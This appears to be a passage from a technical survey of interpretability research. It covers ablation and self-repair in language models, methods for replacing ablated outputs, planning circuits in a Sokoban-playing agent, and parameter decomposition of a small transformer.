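As in the maze example, removing one part at a time is a poor way to find backups. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tested this by ranking 141 heads in GPT-2 Small, including the eight documented backups. Ranking heads by the effect of ablating each one alone placed a backup above a randomly chosen other head 60% of the time, where chance is 50%. This rose to 94% when heads were ranked by how much their importance grew after the three main name movers were removed.

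*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) claims that a later part already opposes the ablated part by a fixed proportion in the intact model, so the apparent compensation is the end of this opposition rather than a repair. It tests the claim in four instruction-tuned models and GPT-2 Small. If a head adds 0.5 and a later neuron always cancels 0.3 of that, leaving 0.2, then a measured loss of 0.2 accurately reflects the head's net effect. Ablation would mislead only someone who wanted to know the head's effect before the neuron reduced it.

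Other evidence suggests that both processes occur. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removed ten heads that retrieve information from earlier text in Pythia-410M, one by one. Heads that suppress copying gradually weakened until almost no suppression was left by the tenth removal, while backup heads contributed more. The backup heads did not respond when the experimenters deleted the retrieval heads' output only from the backup heads' own input, so whatever triggers them must reach them at least partly through other parts of the network.

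Parts of an intact model also oppose one another. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) measured the cosine similarity between each layer's contribution and the next layer's. Cosine similarity is 1 for the same direction, 0 for unrelated directions and −1 for opposite ones. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, neighbouring layers typically scored between −0.15 and −0.3. This is a strong effect, because two random directions in 4,096 dimensions would almost never score below −0.1.

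When Patrawala and colleagues doubled a layer's contribution, the next layer opposed it more strongly. When they removed the contribution, the next layer's output pointed in the same direction as what was missing, especially early in the network. They also found that the next layer cancels some directions almost completely and strengthens others. They propose that a layer writes several candidate interpretations and the next layer removes those that don't fit the context, but they did not test this.

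This mechanism can't account for all self-repair, because it was absent from GPT-2, the model in which researchers first found backup heads. Patrawala and colleagues also caution that the response to removing a layer may have a separate cause. Most of their results come from Llama 3.1 8B, a 2024 model, and may not hold for the leading models of 2026, which are much larger.

Some behaviours may have no compact backup. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) studied how four models distinguish living from non-living things. The researchers removed the connections that seemed responsible, repeated the same search on what remained, and found almost nothing that could make the distinction. This search would have missed a backup spread thinly over many connections.

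### What replaces a disabled part

The rest of the model takes input from every part, so disabling a part means choosing a value to replace its output. The simplest option is zero, but *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to think zero is neutral for a model. The alternatives include the part's average output, its output on another prompt (resample ablation, which McGrath and colleagues used), and its output on a matched prompt that differs only in the relevant detail, such as the names (counterfactual ablation).

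Suppose a head outputs 9 when the next name is Mary and 11 when it is John, the two names are equally common, and the model gives the right name a probability of 99%. Replacing the output with a constant 10 lowers that probability to 50%, for a loss of $-\ln 0.5 \approx 0.69$. Replacing it with the head's output on a random prompt gives the right signal half the time and the wrong one otherwise, so the average loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}(-\ln 0.99 - \ln 0.01) \approx 2.31$, more than three times as high. The effect of replacing the output with zero is hard to predict, because zero is far from anything the later layers have received before.

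All three replacements delete the same information about the prompt. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, attribute the extra loss to "spoofing", in which the replacement makes the model treat the prompt as a different one or puts it in a state that never occurred in training. To reduce spoofing, they replace the output of a part $A$ with the constant that does the least harm:

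$$a^* = \arg\min_{a}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Bigl[\mathcal{L}\bigl(M_A(x,a),\,M(x)\bigr)\Bigr]$$

Here $M(x)$ is the intact model's prediction for prompt $x$, $M_A(x,a)$ is its prediction with the output of $A$ fixed at $a$, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far apart the two predictions are. The numerical search for $a^*$ starts from the average output of $A$ and adjusts it step by step.

A replacement that doesn't depend on the prompt can't produce a lower expected loss than the best constant. If the replacement is random, its expected loss is an average of the losses from different constants, and the best constant's loss is no higher than that average.

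Li and Janson compared the methods on the heads and MLPs of GPT-2 Small in the Mary and John task. They treated counterfactual ablation as the best existing measure of lost information, but it requires matched prompts for each task, and for many tasks these are difficult to design.

| Replacement | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation | Loss from optimal ablation, as a share of this method's loss (median) |
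|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.590 | 11.1% |
| Average output | 0.825 | 33.0% |
| Output on another prompt | 0.828 | 17.7% |
| Average over counterfactual prompts | 0.833 | 31.7% |
| Optimal constant | 0.907 | 100% |
| Output on a counterfactual prompt | 1 | 88.9% |

For a typical part, then, about nine tenths of the loss under zero ablation came from the choice of zero.

Optimal ablation can miss parts that a model needs. A part that gives the same output on every prompt in a task would have a loss of zero under this method, because the best constant to replace its output with is the output it already gives. The model might still fail completely if that output were set to zero. The method measures only the information a part provides about the particular prompt, and a part can have other functions.

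The choice of ablation method also matters when researchers look for a circuit, a small set of parts and connections that can do a task while everything else is ablated. For circuits of 1,000 connections on the name task, Li and Janson's method gave losses 32% lower than counterfactual ablation, 62% lower than replacing outputs with averages and 88% lower than replacing them with outputs from other prompts.

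A low loss doesn't guarantee a good explanation. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), good scores were much easier to get when ablated activations were replaced with activations from other inputs rather than with averages, but the resulting circuits were less satisfying and less complete. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) checked whether circuits reproduce a model's mistakes. One circuit for the name task agreed with the model on 98.7% of the prompts the model got right, but on only 9.3% of those it got wrong. Optimal ablation helped some circuits for another task, but large gaps remained on the name task.

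### Predicting the effect of many removals

Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, asked whether a simple formula could predict what happens when many parts are missing at once. Their method, component attribution, disables random subsets of a model's parts and records its output on one example each time. It then fits a score $w_i$ to every part, so that the output with a set $C'$ of parts disabled is approximately

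$$f(C') \approx b + \sum_{i \notin C'} w_i$$

Shah and colleagues tested the formula by predicting the output for subsets they had not used to fit it. They worked mostly with image classifiers, though they report that the method also made useful predictions for the language models GPT-2 and Phi-2. One classifier had 22,720 filters, the small pattern detectors that make up such networks. They disabled a random 5% of the filters 100,000 times. On new subsets of the same size, the predictions had an average correlation of 0.65 with the real outputs, compared with 0.34 for scores from removing one filter at a time. For a smaller network, the correlation was 0.74 with 10% of the filters disabled and fell only to 0.68 with 15% disabled.

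A correlation of 0.65 means that a plain sum accounts for about 42% of the variation in the outputs. Interactions between filters probably explain some of the rest.

The scores also depend on how many parts are missing at a time. In the maze example, the memory and the planner each had a Shapley value of 30 in both agents. If each part is instead missing independently a tenth of the time, the memory's score is 6 in the redundant agent, because the planner is usually there to replace it, and 54 in the cooperative one. Disabling a small share of the parts therefore gives backups low scores, for much the same reason that single ablations do.

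Shah and colleagues used the scores to edit models. They disabled eight filters in a classifier, which reduced its accuracy on pictures of chain-link fences from 66% to 20% while preserving its overall accuracy.

### An AI agent that explains the parts

*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) reports that programs can now find the parts of a model that matter for a task, but working out what each part does still takes mostly human analysis. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built an AI research agent to do this analysis, using Claude Opus 4.1, a 2025 language model from Anthropic. For each head or MLP in a known circuit, the agent proposed several hypotheses, tested them with prompts it designed, and revised them. It could see which tokens a head attended to, what the head's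 output would predict, and what changed when the agent substituted an output from another prompt. It made 14 tool calls per part on average. Claude then grouped parts with similar functions.

Haklay and colleagues ran the agent on six circuits that people had already explained, and a second language model, GPT-5, judged whether the agent's explanations matched the existing ones. The agent did fairly well, but no better overall than the same model given a fixed set of results and asked to answer immediately. The researchers then found several reasons not to trust the comparison.

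The published explanations were sometimes wrong. Earlier researchers had labelled one attention head in Pythia-160M a "previous token" head, but in 150 samples of ordinary text it attended most to the previous token only 42% of the time. Comparing final answers also gives the agent no credit for running better experiments.

The most serious problem was that Claude could draw on memory. When the researchers asked it directly about the name task in GPT-2, it listed the circuit's heads and their functions without running any experiment. It had never mentioned this knowledge while working on the task, and its explanations still contained mistakes. To test whether it used the evidence, the researchers mixed its experimental results with randomly shuffled ones. Its accuracy hardly changed until the shuffled results made up more than about 70% of the mixture, and then it dropped sharply. Claude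 therefore did use the evidence, but its resistance to moderate noise could come from memory or from the patterns still visible in the data.

Haklay and colleagues also tried a measure that doesn't rely on a published answer. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should hardly affect the model's predictions. They swapped the weights of every pair of heads in five of the circuits and scored, on a scale from −1 to 1, how much more interchangeable heads in the same group were than heads in different groups. For the name task in GPT-2, the human experts' groups scored 0.21, random groups −0.28 and the agent's groups 0.03 on average. Higher-scoring groupings also tended to agree better with the experts', except in Pythia-160M, where there was almost no relation.

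Self-repair could distort this measure too, because two heads with different functions will look interchangeable if later layers compensate for the damage from exchanging them. Haklay and colleagues present the measure as a proof of concept and don't claim that it solves the other problems they found.

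## Finding a planner inside an agent that was not given one: Sokoban

The circuits that researchers have explained in GPT-2 and Pythia do small jobs, such as copying a name. A planner is much larger. Two groups have looked for one in an agent that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, although nobody built a planner into the agent.

### An agent with no search and no model

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets in a walled grid and can't pull them. The levels in these experiments have four boxes and a playing area of 8 by 8 squares.

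The agent is a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC, a design that Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. Its memory has the same layout as the board. Each of the agent's three layers keeps 32 numbers for every square and updates them from the numbers for that square and its neighbours, using the same weights everywhere on the board. The agent runs all three layers three times before each move, and each run through the three layers is called a tick. The memory carries over from one move to the next.

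Unlike MuZero, the DRC has no built-in search procedure or model of the game. It learns by trial and error, with a reward for each box on a target, a larger one for finishing the level and a small penalty for every step. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained a DRC for 250 million steps, after which it solved 97.3% of new levels.

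The agent's behaviour suggests that it plans. It solves more levels if experimenters make it stand still at the start of each one. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) measured a gain of 4.7% from six such pauses. But extra computing time might also help an agent that relies on complicated rules of thumb instead of planning.

Removing parts that the designers built in can't show whether the agent has a planner, because none of those parts is a planner. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) tested the four gates that control what the agent's memory takes in and passes on, replacing them one at a time with their average values at the start of each move. Replacing any one of three gates left the agent unable to solve a single level, while replacing the fourth lowered the solve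 rate by less than 3%. A gate whose removal causes total failure could have almost any function, as could the chip transistors whose removal stopped every game.

### Reading a plan from the activations

Bush and colleagues say that an agent plans if it forms possible sequences of actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and uses them to guide what it does. They began by guessing what a plan would look like in this agent's memory. For each square, they asked which direction the agent would next step onto it from, and which direction it would next push a box off it. The possible answers were up, down, left, right and never. The correct answers depend on what the agent does later, so if its memory contains them, it contains a prediction.

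To look for the answers, they used linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a network's activations. A probe gives each answer $k$ the score

$$l_k = w_k^{\top} g$$

where $g$ is the list of 32 numbers that one layer holds for one square and $w_k$ is a list of learned weights. The answer with the highest score is the prediction. Each probe has only 160 weights, so it can't do much route-finding of its own. As a control, Bush and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on the raw contents of the square.

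The correct answer for most squares is "never", so a useless probe could be right most of the time by always giving that answer. The researchers therefore used the F1 score, which is high only if a probe finds most of the real cases of an answer and raises few false alarms. The table shows the average F1 score over the five answers, where 1 is perfect.

| Input to the probe | Agent's next step onto the square | Next push of a box off the square |
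|---|---|---|
| Raw contents of the square | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| Layer 1 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| Layer 2 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Layer 3 | 0.85 | 0.87 |

The control is easy to beat, because the contents of one square contain no information about the walls around it. Probes that read a block of nine squares did better on the raw board, scoring 0.46 and 0.52, but this was still far below the 0.90 and 0.94 that such probes scored on layer 3.

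Bush and colleagues also tested the alternative that the agent stores an ordered list of its next ten actions. Probes for this list had access to a whole layer at once, but they did only a little better than their controls. The agent seems to store its plan as routes on a map rather than as a list of moves.

### How the plan develops

When the researchers drew the probes' predictions as arrows on the board, they saw routes growing forward from boxes and backward from targets, several at a time. Some routes changed after they ran into an obstacle. The researchers had picked these examples, many from levels designed to make the plans easy to see. They also ran a more systematic test on 1,000 levels, making the agent stand still for five steps, or 15 ticks. The probes' predictions of its later behaviour became more accurate over those ticks.

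Another set of levels tested whether the agent used this extra time to search. The agent starts beside a box at the mouth of a corridor, with a target in the entrance and another box and target at the far end. Pushing the first box onto the nearby target blocks the corridor and makes the level unsolvable. If a search works back from the far end, it should need more time in a longer corridor. To solve at least half of the levels, the agent needed no pauses when the corridor was 2 squares long, one when it was 6, two when it was 10 and three when it was 14. A rule of thumb that responds only to the nearest box would not easily explain this pattern.

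### Editing the plan

A probe can find information that the agent never uses. To test whether the agent acts on its apparent plan, Bush and colleagues added a probe's weights for a chosen answer to the activations at a square:

$$g' = g + w_k$$

The researchers built 200 levels in which the agent could walk a short or a long route, and another 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. Without intervention, the agent took the short route. They added the "never" weights along the short route and the weights for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. They counted an edit as successful if the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they made edits of similar size with random weights.

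| Layer edited | Agent's route: probe weights | Agent's route: random weights | Box's route: probe weights | Box's route: random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random edits worked surprisingly often, so some of the success may come just from disrupting the short route. Their results also varied widely between the five sets of random weights. This doesn't matter much for the agent's own route, where the gap with random edits is large, but the result for boxes in layer 1 is less convincing.

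Disruption is a less plausible explanation when an edit improves the agent's play. Bush and colleagues made 200 more corridor levels, and the agent solved none of them without pauses. Some edits, such as one marking the corridor entrance as a square the agent would step onto, let it solve levels without the pauses it otherwise needed.

The edits were less reliable on ordinary difficult levels. In the 2024 experiments, Taufeeque and colleagues used a more precise edit, which adds only as much of the probe's weights $p$ as it takes to raise the score to a chosen value $\alpha$:

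$$h' = h + \frac{p}{\lVert p\rVert^2}\max(0,\ \alpha - p\cdot h)$$

If $p = (2,1)$ and the activations $h$ are $(1,1)$, the score is 3. Adding $p$ once raises it to 8, which may not be enough. With $\alpha = 13$, the formula adds $p$ twice, which gives $(5,3)$ and a score of exactly 13. The researchers also set the scores of the competing directions to zero.

| What the probe predicts | F1 score | Edits that changed the action as intended |
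|---|---|---|
| Direction of a box's next push | 86.4% | 49.3% |
| Direction of the agent's next move | 72.3% | 7.1% |
| Which box comes next | 74.2% | 5.5% |
| Which target comes next | 54.3% | 4.6% |

Three of these probes predicted something about the agent's behaviour, but editing along their weights hardly changed what it did. The box edits often failed when they would have left a box stuck. The researchers also tried all the alternative directions, counting a success if any of them worked without stranding the box. By this measure, the success rate rose to 82.5% for boxes but reached only 20.7% for the agent's own movements.

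An edit can fail even when the agent uses the edited information. After most edits that imposed a poor plan, the agent formed a better one as soon as the editing stopped. This resembles self-repair in language models, except that the agent computes the replacement plan on later moves. Bush and colleagues repeated their edits at every step, which may be one reason the edits worked so well. Their levels were also simpler.

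Taufeeque and colleagues found that the agent sometimes walks in circles to give itself more time to plan. Its plan changed 60% faster during these loops than at other times. When they trained an agent with a smaller penalty for standing still, it more often stood still instead of walking in circles.

### Channels and weights that carry the plan

The probes show where the plan is but not how the agent produces it. Taufeeque and colleagues investigated this in 2025 by studying the individual channels of a DRC trained for 2 billion steps. Each layer keeps 32 numbers for every square, and a channel is one of those numbers taken across the whole board. The three layers have 96 channels in total, and many can be read without a probe. For example, high activity at a square in a "box right" channel means that the agent will push a box on that square to the right.

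The researchers inspected every channel by hand and classified 59 as path channels: 20 for box movements, 10 for the agent's movements and 29 that combine several directions. Of the other 37, 8 mark targets and other objects, 8 hold the next action, and 21 have no clear meaning. Some path channels cover roughly the next ten moves and others cover later ones, so the agent can plan to push two boxes through the same square in different directions at different times.

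The plan begins at squares next to boxes and targets, where the network's first weights activate the path channels. Other weights, the plan extension kernels, copy this activity to the next square, forwards from a box or backwards from a target. The kernels for going straight are stronger than those for turning, so a route normally turns only when it can't continue straight. Walls produce negative activity, and the same kernels pass it back along the route, which weakens a dead end until another route can replace it. If two routes compete at a square, they suppress each other and the stronger one remains.

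Taufeeque and colleagues tested this account in several ways:

- **Erasing stored information.** They set a group of channels to zero before each update and let the network recalculate them from the current board. Doing this to the 59 path channels lowered the solve rate by 57.6%, and doing it to the other 37 lowered it by 10.5%. A random 37 of the path channels gave a drop of 41.3%, so the difference isn't due to the number of channels.
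- **Changing the next action.** Editing the box-movement channels worked 86.3% of the time, slightly better than the probe's 82.5%. For the agent's own movements the rate was 53.2%, up from 20.7%.
- **Blocking the retreat from dead ends.** The researchers made negative activity positive next to routes that were about to fade. The route then stayed in 85.1% of cases for the long-range channels and 48.9% for the short-range ones, where negative activity also has other uses.
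- **Removing the competition.** In a level with two equally good routes, deleting the weights between the competing channels left both routes active.
- **Strengthening the kernels.** The agent failed on zigzag levels wider than 15 squares because its routes faded before they met. Multiplying the weights that update the memory by 1.2 let it solve them up to 25 squares. Larger factors sometimes made the activity chaotic.

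The last of these is probably the most impressive, because it uses the explanation to fix a failure on boards much larger than those in training. The researchers also found path channels and extension kernels in four other networks they trained independently.

Whether the agent *searches* is more debatable. In 2024, the group reported with low confidence that it doesn't, because they had found no comparison between the values of different plans. The 2025 paper describes a competition between routes, but the route that connects first usually wins, rather than the one with the better predicted result. In one test, the researchers gave the network two unfinished routes, each two squares short of the target, and it chose the 13-square route over the 7-square one. When they left the longer route three squares short, the shorter one won. The agent normally takes short routes because they connect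 sooner, and it doesn't seem to compare their lengths.

The explanation is also incomplete. It doesn't cover how the agent switches between boxes, or why slightly moving an obstacle can change its plan when there is no apparent reason for the change. A linear combination of the features the researchers used to label channels had an average correlation of only 66% with the activity of the box-movement channels. They consider this a lower bound because the comparison leaves out abandoned routes and gradual changes.

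### Is the planner a separable part?

The planner's channels are spread across all three layers and make up more than half of the network's memory. Unlike in MuZero, where the search is separate from the model of the game, the extension kernels here serve as both, because the weights that represent "a box pushed right ends up one square to the right" also extend the route. Deleting those weights would remove the model and the search together.

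Still, we can describe the planner in parts. We can state the function of a box-right channel in a sentence and test it by editing the channel. The kernels are harder to describe alone, because we can't interpret a kernel that copies activity from one channel to another until we know what the channels represent. By the definition used here, only the channels come fairly close to being separable. Yet the channels and kernels together explain a good deal of the agent's behaviour, which counts against the strong claim that understanding requires separable components.

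### Blinding an agent to chosen hazards

An earlier experiment, from 2020, tested an explanation of an agent by predicting how it would fail. The agent plays CoinRun, a video game in which it runs and jumps past buzzsaws and enemies to reach a coin. The researchers calculated how much patterns of activity in a middle layer raised or lowered the agent's estimate of its chance of success. Some of these patterns corresponded to objects, such as buzzsaws or enemies moving left. The researchers then edited the weights by hand to make versions of the agent that were each blind to one kind of object, and ran each version on 10,000 levels.

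| Version of the agent | Levels lost to buzzsaws | Levels lost to enemies moving left | Levels lost to enemies moving right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% |
| Blinded to buzzsaws | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% |
| Blinded to enemies moving left | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% |

This is a double dissociation within a single network, which the comparison of Meyes and colleagues' control agents did not show. It is stronger evidence than most double dissociations because the researchers predicted each failure before making the edit. Enemies that changed direction may partly explain the increase in the bottom right corner.

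The edit only partly blinded the agent to buzzsaws. When the researchers instead made buzzsaws invisible in the game, the original agent lost 32.2% of levels to them, far more than the edited agent did, so the edited network must have had other ways to detect buzzsaws. Repeated editing got the agent about halfway to complete blindness, but going further damaged its other abilities.

### Trying to change an agent's goal

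Unlike routes and hazards, a goal may have no position on the screen. In a preliminary experiment, a researcher tried to find and change the goals of an agent that plays Craftax, a two-dimensional, Minecraft-like game where players gather resources, make tools and fight monsters. The agent was a transformer with about 5 million weights, trained for a billion steps.

Linear probes predicted the agent's supposed goals with high accuracy, but probes trained on the raw observation did about as well. In Craftax, an agent's surroundings and inventory often make it obvious what it should do next. The probes' accuracy was therefore not evidence that the agent represented a goal. Adding the probes' weights to the agent's activations also didn't make it pursue a different goal.

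The researcher then trained copies of the agent on narrower rewards, such as one for killing cows, and transplanted the changed weights into the original. Transplanting 500 to 50,000 of the 5 million weights was enough for the original to match the retrained copy on the new task.

The extra training changes what the agent does, but it doesn't show where the original agent's goals were stored. It may have strengthened an existing habit, such as attacking a nearby cow, or created a new one. The researcher thinks the agent has reflexes tied to particular goals, and found no sign of long-range reasoning that could be directed at a new target. The method also requires retraining a copy for every goal, so it can't redirect the agent to an arbitrary goal.

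### From small game players to larger agents

Sokoban suits these methods unusually well. The DRC has only 1.29 million weights, and its memory is laid out like the board, so a researcher can look for a plan at the square where the plan applies. Researchers could also guess fairly easily what a plan would consist of. A language model booking a flight has no such board, and its plan could take many forms, so if a probe finds nothing, the researcher may have looked for the wrong thing.

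Bush and colleagues also report signs of planning in DRCs with different numbers of layers and ticks, in a Sokoban agent with a different type of network, and in an agent that plays a small version of Pac-Man. They leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment. Taufeeque and colleagues warn that other networks and games may lead to quite different algorithms.

The training environment may matter as much as the network's size. The CoinRun researchers trained agents on between 100 and 100,000 levels and rated whether the patterns they found made sense. On average, they could interpret about 20% of the patterns in agents trained on 100 levels and 84% in agents trained on 100,000, perhaps because an agent that sees few levels can memorise them. The ratings were subjective and based on two agents at each setting. If the trend holds more widely, a large agent with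 varied training could be easier to interpret in this respect than a small one that has memorised its task.

Taufeeque and colleagues point out that existing explanations of language models mostly cover simpler algorithms than the DRC's, even though the models are far more complex. Some of the most extensive explanations also describe what happens on a particular prompt, whereas an account of the weights, like the one for Sokoban, applies to every input.

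## Searching for the components: parameter decomposition of a language model

A language model has no board-shaped memory to guide a search for its parts. Experimenters can disable its heads and layers, but these may not be the parts that do separate jobs. An optimisation procedure can search for the parts instead. In 2026, researchers at the interpretability company Goodfire and elsewhere applied this approach to the weights of a small language model, using ablation to decide what counts as a part.

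### Why reverse engineering needs parts

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) divides reverse engineering into three steps. Researchers break a network into simpler parts, propose what each part does and how the parts interact, and test those proposals. If a test fails, they revise the proposal or how they divided the network. They can't skip these steps by assuming that a network solves a problem as a person would. For example, one small transformer learned to add numbers that wrap around, as hours do on a clock, by using Fourier transforms, and researchers worked out its method only afterwards.

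*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, Goodfire, 2026) starts from the premise that reverse engineering requires simpler parts that people can study in relative isolation. This premise is close to the strong thesis about decomposition, but it is specifically about reverse engineering. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding more loosely, as the ability to use knowledge of a network's mechanisms to predict its behaviour or achieve some other practical goal, which leaves open whether the mechanisms have to be separable.

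Neurons, attention heads and layers are the obvious candidates for a model's components, but poor ones. A neuron often responds to several unrelated things, and so do many heads. Layers are too coarse, and some representations seem to spread across several of them.

One possible reason is superposition, the hypothesis that a network can represent more features than it has dimensions, as long as few are active at once. For example, three features can share two neurons if their directions are 120 degrees apart. When one feature has strength 1, measuring along either of the other two directions gives −0.5, so setting negative values to zero leaves only the active feature. But each neuron helps represent at least two features, so studying one neuron alone would be confusing.

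### Dividing the activations

A sparse autoencoder searches a network's activations for such directions. It is a small network with one very wide hidden layer. Its first half turns the activations into a much longer list of numbers, called latents. Its second half rebuilds the activations by adding up one direction for each active latent. Training rewards accurate rebuilding with few active latents, in the hope that each latent will represent a single feature.

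A transcoder has the same two halves, but it predicts the activations of the next layer instead of rebuilding its input. Researchers can therefore replace an MLP with it and trace how latents in one layer affect latents in later ones. In a cross-layer transcoder, each latent can contribute to the output of several layers.

Sharkey and colleagues list several problems with these methods. When researchers inserted an autoencoder with 16 million latents into GPT-4, the model predicted text only as well as one trained with 10% of GPT-4's computing power. A linear formula can predict much of the error from the original activations, so the error isn't just noise. Adding latents reduces the error but tends to split a general latent, such as one for cats, into separate ones for Siamese and Persian cats. In the extreme, every piece of training data would have its own latent. Researchers disagree about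 whether milder splitting is a problem. The latents also depend on the text used to train the autoencoder. Autoencoders trained on ordinary text generally had no good latent for refusing a harmful request, while ones trained on chats did.

A more basic criticism is that activations are the results of a network's computation, while the weights carry it out. A list of active latents doesn't show how the weights turned one set of latents into the next. A transcoder offers an account of that step, but Bushnaq and colleagues object that it is a different kind of function from the layer it replaces, so it may compute the same output differently. Researchers have also found it hard to apply these methods to computations spread across several attention heads.

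### Dividing the weights

Most of a transformer's weights are in matrices, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. Bushnaq and colleagues write each matrix as a sum of very simple matrices, called subcomponents, plus a remainder:

$$W = \sum_c U_c V_c^{\top} + \Delta$$

Each subcomponent measures how much of the direction $V_c$ is present in the input and writes that amount of the direction $U_c$ to the output. If $V_c = (1,0)$ and $U_c = (0,2)$, the subcomponent doubles the first number in the input and puts the result in second place, so $(3,5)$ becomes $(0,6)$. A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, which allows for superposition.

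There are endless ways to write a matrix as a sum like this, so the method needs a reason to prefer one. It assumes that a network doesn't use all of its mechanisms on every input. A subcomponent counts as unused on an input if the experimenters can remove it, wholly or partly, without changing the model's output. A second network examines the model's activations and predicts each subcomponent's causal importance $g_c$ at each token, from 0 (removable) to 1 (needed in full). The researchers then multiply each subcomponent by a number $m_c$ between $g_c$ and 1:

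$$W' = \sum_c m_c\, U_c V_c^{\top} + m_\Delta \Delta, \qquad m_c \in [g_c, 1]$$

The remainder always has an importance of 0, so $m_\Delta$ can take any value from 0 to 1. If the importances are right, the altered model should give nearly the same predictions as the original for every permitted choice of these numbers.

The training objective has five terms, each with its own weight $\beta$:

$$\mathcal{L} = \beta_1 \mathcal{L}_{\text{adversarial}} + \beta_2 \mathcal{L}_{\text{random}} + \beta_3 \mathcal{L}_{\text{importance}} + \beta_4 \mathcal{L}_{\text{frequency}} + \beta_5 \mathcal{L}_{\Delta}$$

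The first two terms measure how far the altered model's predictions are from the original's. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{random}}$ uses random values of $m$, while $\mathcal{L}_{\text{adversarial}}$ uses an optimiser to search for the permitted values that make the predictions differ most. The third term sums the importances, each raised to a power $p$, which pushes the method to explain each prediction with as few subcomponents as possible. The fifth term keeps the remainder small.

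The fourth term discourages subcomponents that do several unrelated jobs. It multiplies each importance by a quantity that grows with how often the subcomponent is used. Suppose one subcomponent does two jobs, each on three tokens of a batch, with an importance of 1 every time. The third term gives a penalty of 6 whether or not the jobs are separated. Apart from a constant factor, the fourth gives $6\log_2 7 \approx 16.8$ for the combined subcomponent and $2 \times 3\log_2 4 = 12$ for two separate ones, so it favours separating the jobs.

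The method has to test combinations of removals because removing subcomponents all at once can hide their individual effects. If one subcomponent raises a logit by 3 and another lowers it by 3, removing both leaves the logit unchanged but removing either one alone changes it, so both have to count as important. The redundant maze agent is the opposite case, since it can lose its memory or its planner but not both. If both counted as unimportant, both could be removed, so one of them has to count as important. The method would therefore detect a redundancy that single ablations miss, although the rule doesn't determine which of the two to keep.

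Testing combinations also rules out decompositions that are just lookup tables. Such a decomposition has a separate component for every training example, chosen to give the right output when all the others are off, and has no connection to how the model works. It fails when some of the other components stay partly on, because they interfere with the output.

The experimenters shrink weights, so they don't have to choose a replacement for a missing activation. This is still a form of zero ablation, because a fully removed subcomponent outputs zero. Unlike ordinary zero ablation, however, the method uses a training procedure that optimizes for subcomponents that can be set to zero harmlessly when the model isn't using them.

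### From toy models to a language model

This method is the third in a series. Braun and colleagues introduced the first, attribution-based parameter decomposition, in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025). They used gradients to estimate how much each component contributed to an output, kept only the few with the highest estimates, and trained those to reproduce the output. Each component was a full set of weights, so a hundred components would take a hundred times as much memory as the model.

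*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) introduced the subcomponents that need less compute, the network that predicts their importance, and the random partial removals. Its method recovered the known mechanisms of several toy models. These tests serve the same purpose as lesioning a chip with a known design, and the method did much better on them than transistor lesions did on the chip. But the toy models are far simpler than a chip, and the researchers knew in advance which subcomponents belonged together. The 2026 version added the adversarial removals and the frequency penalty.

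### The parts of a 67-million-parameter model

Bushnaq and colleagues trained a transformer with four layers and 67 million parameters on a large collection of text, then decomposed its 24 weight matrices, not counting those that convert tokens to and from numbers. They allowed for 38,912 subcomponents, of which 9,972 were in use after training. On average, the model needed 205 of these per token, or about 2%.

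Allowing between half and four times as many subcomponents hardly changed the number in use. Transcoders, by contrast, used almost all their latents at every size tested. The subcomponents therefore don't seem to keep splitting into narrower ones, although a stable number doesn't guarantee that the method finds the same subcomponents each time.

The next table shows how well the model predicts text with different subcomponents in place. The last column gives the share of the original training that would produce an equally good model.

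| Weights in use | Prediction loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents, without the remainder | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Unimportant subcomponents reduced by random amounts | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

The increases in loss are small, but they matter because even small improvements late in training take a lot of compute. The model does better with random fractions of its unimportant subcomponents than with none of them, so together they must still contribute something. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that they decomposed almost a whole model, while replacing just one layer of GPT-4 with an autoencoder reduced its performance to that of a model trained with 10% of the compute. They add that the comparison is only fair if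 both models were trained about equally efficiently.

The results were much worse under adversarial removal. The researchers measured how much the predictions changed using the KL divergence, which is 0 for identical predictions and reached about 67 when they set all the weight matrices to zero. It was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for harmful removals, 3.8 after 80 steps, and 40 after 320. Removing some combinations of supposedly unimportant subcomponents therefore changes the predictions a great deal.

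It isn't clear how much this counts against the decomposition. Bushnaq and colleagues want more robustness than they achieved, but not complete robustness, because a determined adversary can exploit tiny amounts of interference from circuits that are idle for practical purposes. They suggest testing whether a decomposition withstands the removals that someone would realistically perform. This test is sensible for editing a model, but less satisfying for judging whether the parts are the model's real mechanisms, because the result depends on what people plan to do with those parts.

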